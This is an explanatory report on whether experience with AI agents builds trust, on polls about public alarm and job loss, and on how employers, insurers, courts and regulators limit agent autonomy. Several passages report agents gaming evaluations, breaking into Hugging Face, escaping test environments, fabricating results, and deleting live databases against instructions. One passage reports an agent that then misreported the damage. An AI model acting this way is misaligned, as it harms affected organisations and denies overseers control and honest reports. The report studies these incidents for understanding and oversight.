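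Gathering direct evidence about week-long tasks takes much longer than it does for hour-long tasks. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 5% of the time, a manager would need to see 59 successes in a row, because an agent that failed 5% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of doing that (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05). If an hour-long task takes 15 minutes to specify and check, the manager can get through 59 of them in about two working days. If a week-long task takes half a day to specify and a day to check, 59 of them take almost 18 weeks of full-time work. By then the company may have switched to a newer model with different weaknesses. Several managers could pool their results, but only if their tasks were similar.

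A week's work also makes checking more important. Checking is worth the time if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of a serious mistake, d is the chance that the check catches it, L is the number of hours lost if nobody does, and c is the number of hours the check takes.

Suppose an agent has a 4% chance of making a mistake on an hour-long task, a missed mistake loses 4 hours of work, and a check catches 80% of mistakes. Checking saves about 8 minutes on average, so it is worth doing only if it takes less time than that. Now suppose the chance of a mistake on a week-long task is 50%, and a missed mistake loses 100 hours. An 8-hour check that catches 80% of mistakes saves 40 hours on average, so it is worth doing.

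But a check that catches only 10% of mistakes saves 5 hours, less than the check takes. A manager who skims the agent's work and rarely finds anything could correctly conclude that skimming is a waste of time, and then stop checking altogether when they should check more carefully. Some of Anthropic's staff worried in 2025 that they were losing the deeper skills needed to write and check code. If that happens widely, careful checks will also become less useful, just as agents take on longer jobs.

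For now, agents' frequent failures on week-long tasks should limit this kind of complacency. People stop paying attention to systems that are nearly always right, but an agent that ruins half its migrations gives them good reason to keep checking its work. The danger grows if failures become rare but remain expensive, or if nobody notices them for months.

### How to find out whether use changes minds

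A survey might find that people who use agents every day trust them more than people who don't. That could mean use builds trust, that trusting people start using agents sooner, or that some jobs encourage both because their results are easy to check. In interviews with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic found that 69% of workers mentioned a stigma around using AI at work, so some people may also understate how much they use or trust it.

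*From Delegation to Action Approval* also reports a correlation without showing which factor causes the other. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor their agents agreed more strongly that they had approved code they didn't fully understand. Demanding supervision may lead people to approve such code, or not understanding the code may make monitoring more demanding.

Surveying the same people twice would show whose views had changed, but agents keep improving, so a rise in trust over six months might come from the users' experience or from better agents. People who had a bad experience may also have stopped using agents and dropped out of the survey.

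Random assignment would solve most of these problems. A company planning to give agents to all its staff could randomly choose half to get them first. After six months, it would offer both groups the same agent for the same unfamiliar task and record how much freedom each person gave it. Because the agent would be the same, improvements in the technology could not explain a difference between the groups. The company could also plant a few harmless errors in the agent's work. If experienced users gave the agent more freedom and caught as many errors as the others, their trust would look justified, but if they caught fewer, habit would be the better explanation.

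The study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of people who let the agent run without approval. The software company that He and colleagues studied had 802 developers, which would have been enough if it had assigned them to groups individually. Assigning whole teams is more practical because colleagues influence one another, but it would take more people.

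In August, auto mode became the default for Claude Code's individual and team customers but remained optional for large organizations. By comparing how the two groups' choices changed over the following weeks, Anthropic may be able to estimate whether people who work without approval requests come to prefer working that way. The groups differ in many other ways, so this would be weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

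Dietvorst's experiments come closest to such a trial so far, because people were randomly assigned to gain experience with the model or not. Experience made them less willing to rely on it. But the experiments lasted under an hour and used a simple forecasting model whose errors people saw immediately. Experience with an agent that works well for months, and whose mistakes are discovered slowly if at all, could easily make people more willing to rely on it.

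## Do mistakes and job losses turn the public against AI autonomy?

Most Americans don't want AI to make important decisions about people on its own, but agents' mistakes don't seem to be the main reason. Opinion of AI had already worsened before agents could do a day's work, and the best before-and-after comparison shows no further drop after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Fear of losing jobs has clearly grown, although it is uncertain how many office jobs AI has already eliminated.

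### How clumsy agents could cause alarm

Some AI safety writers predict that experience with weak agents will make the public less willing to let AI act alone. They expect these agents to be useful enough that firms adopt them widely, but to make mistakes that regularly embarrass those firms.

Embarrassing mistakes would continue even as agents improved, because firms would keep trying them on harder work. Once an agent handles refunds well, some firm will try it on contract disputes. An agent may be worth its price even if it does only half of a job, and real jobs contain surprises that tests leave out. Heavier use also means more failures. At OpenAI, agents' failure rate on two-to-four-hour tasks fell by less than a third between March and October, but researchers' use of agents grew 11-fold from May to October. If the number of tasks grew as fast, the total number of failures rose nearly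 eightfold.

Some failures would look like bad intent. Suppose a manager tells an agent to make the billing totals match by Friday, and it deletes the accounts that don't match. The agent has taken a terrible shortcut to the goal the manager set, but the manager may well think it was trying to hide a problem. People would argue over whether such cases were errors or signs that the agent had its own aims, and either way they would come to associate AI with dishonesty.

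The forecast also assumes that people will see agents as actors rather than tools. People see a spreadsheet with a wrong total as broken, but they are quick to see intentions in anything that, like an agent, writes out a plan, chooses between options and reports on what it has done. Evolution may have favored this habit because missing a predator is more dangerous than mistaking the wind for one.

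If all this happens, distrusting agents becomes common sense while they are still too weak to do enormous damage. The forecast compares this to the shift in attitudes to Covid between February and March 2020. Voters would ask for restrictions, safety research would get more money, and the people building stronger systems would have to defend their work to their families.

### Why the alarm might not come, or might not matter

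Firms may stop using agents that embarrass them. An employer can quietly withdraw a bad agent without the awkwardness of demoting a person, and can keep an agent that does one job well in that job indefinitely. But a firm that has already let its staff go may prefer to patch the agent's problems rather than admit the mistake and rehire people. The agent's errors may also harm AI's reputation more than the firm's profits.

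The objection that the public may never see the strongest systems is harder to answer. If governments restrict these systems or companies keep them for internal use, people will judge AI by weaker office agents that make mistakes such as losing an invoice, while far more capable agents work in laboratories. Supporters of the forecast accept that public alarm could then be almost useless, though it might still make some decision-makers more careful.

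Public alarm might also fail to slow AI development. In AI 2027, the public is firmly against AI by August 2027 and the fictional leading company has an approval rating of minus 40%, but the company keeps building. People who expect alarm to matter reply that slower progress toward advanced AI would give the public more time with agents than the scenario does. They add that alarm could raise funding for safety research even if it came too late for new laws. The reply depends on there being enough time, and a weak-agent stage of seven months would leave very little.

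### Two kinds of warning incident

The Hugging Face break-in is the most prominent test of the forecast so far. OpenAI was giving its agents cybersecurity problems, some impossible to solve. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), about 1,200 agents worked together to cheat, and they attacked Hugging Face as part of an attempt to learn how to exploit the system that evaluated them. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that agents had been breaking into systems unnoticed for two months before the attack. They also exposed some of OpenAI's internal data to the public internet.

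Parts of this fit the forecast closely. The agents attacked another company to do well on a test, though nobody had told them to and no person would have approved it. Some also wrote about "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm", which made them look very much like actors in their own right.

But these agents were competent, and that worried the investigators. Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the break-in for METR, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

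The break-in also supports the objection about hidden systems. The agents ran on OpenAI's internal models, and the public learned what those models could do only after they had attacked someone else. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the week of the attack. The investigators had so much data that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to search it. They weren't confident they would have noticed if the model had lied to them.

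Ordinary workplace failures are much smaller. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. The agent deleted the live database, including records of more than 1,000 executives, after Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without permission. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began separating test databases from the ones customers use.

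This case is closer to the forecast, because the agent disobeyed an instruction and then gave a false account of the damage. But the fix was a technical limit on what the agent could access. A customer could welcome that limit and then let the agent work alone for longer, so this kind of failure doesn't necessarily make people want agents to have less autonomy.

### Opinion before and after the break-in

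In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 53% in September, about two months after the break-in.

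If each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, the margin on the difference between them is about 4 points. The true change since March could be anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 2. That is consistent with a small increase in alarm, but not with a rise like the one in the early weeks of Covid.

Polls about the pace of AI don't show a jump either, though they come from different organizations and are harder to compare. In January, 57% of Americans in a Blue Rose Research (2026) poll said AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% in a late September poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Small differences in the answer choices affect these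 results a lot. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% said too fast, well above the September figure.

Most of the rise in public concern about AI came before agents could do long tasks. In 2021, 37% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) put the figure at 50% in June 2025, and a year later it was 52%. Among people aged 30 and over, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) dates most of the rise to the first two years. At that time METR's estimate of the best model's time horizon was about four minutes, so experience with long-running agents can't explain that early rise.

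People who describe their worries about AI in their own words rarely focus on agents' mistakes. In Pew's 2025 survey, those who rated AI's risks as high most often mentioned that it could weaken human skills and relationships. A Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) most feared that self-driving trucks would take over the work, and mentioned the film *Terminator* when talking about control.

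One sign of stronger feeling comes from Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which reports that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed the break-in while the survey was under way, between July 5 and August 1, so the researchers could compare people who answered before the news with people who answered after it. With 5,154 respondents split fairly evenly, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 4 percentage points, provided that early and late respondents were otherwise similar.

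An incident could also make people care more about AI without changing their opinion of it. In January, Blue Rose found that voters ranked AI only 29th out of 39 issues in importance, but that its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. A voter who had mildly disliked AI since 2023 might start choosing candidates on that basis while still giving pollsters the same answer about AI's harms.

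### Are the parties splitting?

Public alarm is less likely to produce limits on AI if it becomes partisan, and the evidence on whether it has is mixed. In the September AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov had found a much smaller gap around the start of June, 71% to 66%. Some of the change may come from comparing different pollsters, but President Trump's opposition to a slowdown could also have changed Republicans' views.

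Rutgers found that confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats between late 2024 and August 2026, and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Overall confidence stayed at 46%. Agents' mistakes are an unlikely cause of these opposite shifts, because members of both parties use the same agents. The shifts are easier to explain as a response to who holds power and which politicians support the industry.

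Democrats and Republicans still agree that humans should control AI. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. So far, polarization has affected how people feel about the speed of AI and the people in charge of it more than whether they want a person to have the final say.

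Americans are also unusually worried about AI, so their opinions are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. In Pew's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. The median across the countries was 34%.

### Fear of losing jobs

More reliable agents should reduce fears about safety, but they are a bigger threat to the people whose jobs they do. So even if good results persuade users to let agents do more on their own, the same results could turn the users' colleagues against the agents.

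Job fears have grown quickly. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete* (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac polls, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The share who feared that AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Pew asked about the next 20 years and found a slower rise, from 64% expecting fewer jobs in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%.

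The change in employment is less clear. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. If white-collar employment was on trend in April 2023, the other 800,000 missing jobs are ones that the trend predicted would be added after that date but weren't.

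The report names AI as a possible cause. Weak AI agents can't have caused most of the gap, because the decline began in 2023 and the best agents couldn't do a day of software work until about the start of 2026. Earlier chatbots may have contributed, and so may higher interest rates and the hiring spree after the pandemic, which left many technology firms with more staff than they wanted. A trend line based on the years before 2020 can't separate these causes.

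The gap comes from employers not hiring people rather than laying them off. People who are laid off know when it happened and which company to blame, but a graduate who sends out 100 applications and hears nothing may never find out whether AI played a part. This could be one reason young people's views have changed so much. In Pew's June survey, a majority of adults under 30 said for the first time that they were more concerned than excited about AI.

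Call centers are a better-known example of replacement. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

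In the Philippines, one of the largest centers of the business, the industry association says firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* Both sets of figures can be right. The association counts other outsourced office work as well as call centers, and companies in rich countries may be moving work to the Philippines while automating some of it. The association also has an interest in presenting the industry as healthy. Calls are short tasks, so these figures are only indirect evidence about weak AI agents.

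Some critics of the forecast of public alarm expect that, until AI is as capable as a person in every area, it will affect jobs much as earlier labor-saving technology did. The public could still react strongly, since many people already fear losing work. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found early in the year that 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

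Job fears and safety fears also tend to go together. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reports a September poll in which people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. Requiring a person to approve an agent's decisions appeals to people with either fear, because it provides a check on the agent and keeps a person employed.

### What people object to

Few Americans reject AI altogether. In 2025, nearly three quarters told Pew they would let it help at least a little with everyday tasks, and by the summer of 2026, Rutgers found that 72% had used at least one major AI tool. But most want development to slow down. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% said companies should slow down, and 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. This is compatible with the CBS poll, which found very few people who wanted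 to stop completely, because the 30% chose a conditional pause.

People object most to AI making important decisions without supervision. In a Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision, unsupervised, about hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Many more would accept it as an assistant, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. But between 45% and 54% didn't want AI involved in these decisions at all, even as an assistant.

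People are more open to AI autonomy when the stakes are lower. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, asked about eight medical tasks. For translating for a patient, 26% would let AI work alone, and another 52% would accept it if a person did a final review. Only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46% wanted it to have no part in them. The stakes of most office work that companies might give to an agent fall between these two. A mistake in moving billing records, for example, is expensive and annoying, but unlike a wrong decision on an insurance claim, it can't deny anyone an operation.

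Questions like these also put people in the position of the patient or the job applicant. A manager who gives an agent a week of work saves time, while a customer may suffer from its mistakes. The same person could let an agent run all weekend at work and be furious if a bank let one handle their loan application. So the polls are better evidence of where the public would resist agents than of how much freedom office workers will give them. Yam and colleagues also found that people with higher incomes and more education were more open to AI in all eight tasks, and many office workers belong to that group.

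People still worry more about human misuse of AI than about autonomous agents. In September, Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents. This counts against the idea that the public already sees AI mainly as something that acts on its own, though a third is a large minority. The March report gives no comparable figure.

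Many people who use AI regularly still worry about it. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's early 2026 survey found a larger difference. The table shows the share of each group whose answers about AI were positive or negative overall.

| | Positive | Equally both | Negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
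| Heavy users | 23% | 38% | 34% | 5% |
| Light users | 15% | 31% | 47% | 8% |
| Non-users | 11% | 20% | 46% | 23% |

Light users were as negative as people who didn't use AI, and even heavy users were more often negative than positive. If use won people over, we would expect light users to fall between non-users and heavy users. The heavy users may have liked AI from the start. They may also be overconfident. In a Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, but they averaged 49% correct on a 12-statement quiz, against 48% for everyone.

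### Do repeated failures dull alarm?

A long run of minor failures could make people less worried about AI. If agents keep making mistakes and nothing terrible follows, people may conclude that mistakes are normal and that someone always fixes them. They could also decide that such incompetent systems will never be dangerous or take their jobs.

By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For example, agents escaped from test environments, made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

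Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) that people's reactions to a narrow escape depend on how they interpret it. Those who saw a hurricane that had spared them as a disaster that didn't occur became less likely to protect themselves against the next one, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost occurred became more likely to do so.

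A reasonable customer might feel safer after Replit's database was deleted, because the data came back and the company added a safeguard. The Hugging Face break-in could also seem reassuring if people focus on the limited damage and believe the agents only wanted a better test score. But people could instead conclude that the damage was limited only because the agents had that goal, and that the same abilities would be disastrous if used for another.

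An outsider can't tell which of these interpretations is correct without knowing why the agents behaved as they did. This is one reason METR wants independent researchers to investigate the worst incidents. It also wants them to ask whether the agents would have done something more severe in different circumstances. A company that describes only what went wrong and how it fixed the problem encourages the calmer interpretation, whether or not it is correct.

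The polls don't show that alarm has faded. Quinnipiac's harm question stayed within two points between March and September, and Pew's measure of concern rose by two points in the year to June. The results could look the same if each incident frightened some people and bored others. A warning can also have an effect without changing public opinion if it reaches decision-makers. After the break-in, OpenAI slowed some of its research and strengthened its monitoring, and members of Congress cited the attack in arguing for new laws. Cotra worried that AI was improving so fast that there might not be another warning "before it's too late".

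## How are employers, insurers, courts and regulators setting limits?

Institutions' rules for AI agents cover who must approve an agent's riskier actions, who pays for its mistakes and who must be able to stop it. Few institutions limit how long an agent may work alone. Employers and insurers can already enforce such rules, and courts are applying older law to AI. The EU has postponed its main duty of human oversight until December 2027, and as of early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the bills that would limit the most capable systems.

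### Employers and approval

An employer can give an agent permission in stages. In a billing migration, the agent might be allowed to read the live records but write only to a copy. It would then need an employee's approval before changing anything that affects customers. Giving the agent its own login lets the company keep a log of what it did and who approved it. If the agent uses an employee's login instead, it can do anything that employee can, including things nobody meant to delegate.

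In December 2025, a service that Amazon's customers use to track their cloud spending was disrupted for 13 hours in part of China. The Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to a system, and that Kiro had decided to delete and recreate it. Amazon blamed the engineer's permissions, which were broader than expected, and said the same thing could have happened with any other tool. Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a reason to blame the permissions rather than the agent. Amazon also began requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

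That rule makes sense whichever account is right, because a bad command does the same damage whether a person or an agent wrote it. A colleague who sees a few such requests a week may also read them more carefully than a user who sees dozens an hour. Anthropic found that such users approve nearly all of them.

In spring 2026, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* predicted that a new record for autonomous work would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. A company also needs to know how much damage a failure could cause, which depends mostly on what the agent can access.

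### Insurers and the cost of errors

Many business liability policies don't mention AI, so the insurer and the customer are left to argue after a loss about whether the policy covers an agent's mistake. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to avoid this argument by adding standard exclusions for generative AI, written by Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the industry. Some insurers wanted broader exclusions. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, and that WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to any use of AI, actual or alleged. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point.

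Insurers worry more about thousands of claims at once than about one huge claim. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million because of an agent in a given year. If the losses are independent, their insurer will pay about $10 million a year and almost never more than $20 million. If all the companies use the same model and the losses come only from faults that hit all of them at once, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but an insurer with $20 million set aside would go bankrupt that year.

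Other insurers are selling coverage for AI failures. In 2025 the startup Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for losses when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. A chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% might qualify. An agent that has failed half its week-long tasks from the start would not, because its performance hasn't dropped.

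A company bears the whole of any uninsured loss, so it has good reason to keep a person in charge of large refunds. An insurer could also require this as a condition of the policy, much as fire insurers require sprinklers.

### Courts, contracts and professional duties

In the best-known ruling on an AI system's statements, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada in February 2024 to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, over wrong information from its chatbot. In 2022 the chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to a grandmother's funeral, that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after the trip, contrary to the policy on the airline's own web page. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected that argument. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, but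 few companies would want to try the same defense.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by nearly every US state, allows an "electronic agent" to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what it did. If an agent migrating billing records offers customers a discount for accepting a new payment date, the company may well have to honor it.

Mistakes are harder to deal with. In 2020 Singapore's highest court ruled that a trading platform had been wrong to cancel trades in which computer programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. A program can't know that a price is absurd, so the court looked at what the programmer had known when writing it. That approach suits a program with fixed rules, but it works less well for a language model, because the people who trained it or gave it a task may not have had any particular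 offer in mind.

Lawyers have a further duty because they vouch for what they file. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court cases invented by ChatGPT and then standing by them. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, allows lawyers to use generative AI but holds them responsible for the result. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers who charge by the hour may bill for time spent instructing the AI and reviewing its work, but not for the time it saved them. This gives them some financial reason to review carefully. The opinion is only advice, and state authorities and courts are responsible for disciplining lawyers.

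A company that has paid for its agent's mistake may still want the developer to share the cost. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* describes the AI LEAD Act, a September 2025 Senate bill that would let injured people sue the developer over a defective design. A business that had only used the product could ask to be dismissed from the case, as long as the developer was available and solvent. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) summarizes a discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would treat a business as a developer if it misused the product or substantially changed it. Neither proposal was law when Congress left for the midterm elections. Rules like these would probably make businesses more willing to let agents act alone and developers less willing to allow it.

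### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to make human oversight possible. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on it too much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that they must also be able to override the system's output and interrupt it, for example with a stop button.

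Much office work is outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, workforce management, credit checks and the pricing of life and health insurance among the areas in that category. An agent that screens job applicants would normally need human oversight under Article 14, but one that moves billing records would not. Employers that use high-risk systems must also make sure the people overseeing them are competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

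None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were both behind schedule. Legal 500 notes that the new dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't count on another delay.

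In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the Omnibus's changes more cosmetic than real, and thinks the EU has gained time without fixing rules that demand too much. The Omnibus did strengthen enforcement. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the AI Office can now inspect companies and fine them up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing violations.

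Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A supplier could launch a recruitment agent in November 2027 and avoid Article 14 until it made such a change. Suppliers often replace the model inside an agent every few months, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

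Even when Article 14 applies, it won't guarantee that oversight works. The supplier must enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias, but the article doesn't specify how many errors they have to catch. The act is stricter when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, and two people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

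### Three bills in Congress

The main federal proposals in the United States would regulate the companies that build the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

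| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards | Revision outlined in November |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before release | Announced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards before release | Discussion draft |

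The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. It would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against other people or companies, which could include a lot of ordinary harm. It would let regulators require AI companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", and Hashim and colleagues think this would allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Such a ban would affect the companies that use agents most heavily. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months.

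The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The July text, in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. A failed billing migration could not cause that much harm, so employers, insurers and courts mostly set the limits for ordinary office work.

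Other bills differ over who could order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act would give that power to the Department of Homeland Security, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not have covered that incident, which started during a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has shown lawmakers a draft under which only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request.

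The government has already stopped models without any of these laws. CNA reports that in June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current approach as de facto licensing. Companies may therefore need permission under a framework that the administration had not made public by mid-October.

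Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the party's Senate majority at 56 to 44, four short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster. President Trump, who has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, could also veto a bill. Lau and colleagues think the states may act first.

### California and the European Commission

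On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under existing law over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, accusing it of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim.

OpenAI has described the break-in as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's complaint treats it as the company's own conduct and calls it "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested its models. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that Bonta accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Air Canada's case was a similar but much smaller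 dispute, and the airline lost because it was responsible for what it presented to customers. To prove a public nuisance, California must also show that it affected a community or a considerable number of people.

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, but it could count them differently. The other remedies are a bigger threat to OpenAI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give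 up any profits from the risky practices.

The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into other organizations during tests. The proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. So far the Commission has only asked for information, and KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that it received the companies' answers on November 24. Fines could reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales.

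Anthropic and OpenAI may argue that the AI Act exempts research. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. If courts accept this, a company could be held responsible for an escaped agent even if it had never released it.

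### Will success win permission?

Scott Alexander expects regulation to slow AI down but not stop it. In *My AI Opinions*, he predicts that AI's success in jobs that need no government approval will provide enough evidence of safety to win approval for other jobs.

Driverless cars are a good precedent. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied 25 million miles of Waymo's driving and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Utah is gathering evidence for medicine in a similar way. In January 2026 the state began a pilot that lets the startup Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for common drugs without a doctor's approval, once doctors have reviewed the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If none of the 250 contained a serious error, the state could be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors was below about 1.2%.

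Both cases involve many similar decisions with countable results. A crash leads to an insurance claim, but a poor merger report may never produce a result that a regulator could count. Success in unregulated office work may therefore be little help to a regulator deciding whether an agent should give legal advice.

A hospital might accept that an agent makes fewer errors than its doctors and still refuse to use it because its insurance doesn't cover the agent's mistakes. Professional bodies can also object to evidence that threatens their members' work. The head of the American Medical Association warned that Utah's pilot posed serious risks without doctors' involvement. Doctors have an interest in saying so, but they may also know best what can go wrong with a routine prescription.

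Regulators can withdraw permission quickly after an accident. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California regulators suspended Cruise's permits, partly because they believed the company had withheld information about the accident. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Waymo kept its permits and expanded. Regulators could act against Cruise alone because the two companies had built separate systems. Limiting the response to one business will be harder if thousands of businesses use the same few AI models.

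Some supporters of strict controls agree with Alexander about where this leads. In a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network backed the kill switch bill on the grounds that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that an agent is safer to start if there is a reliable way to stop it.

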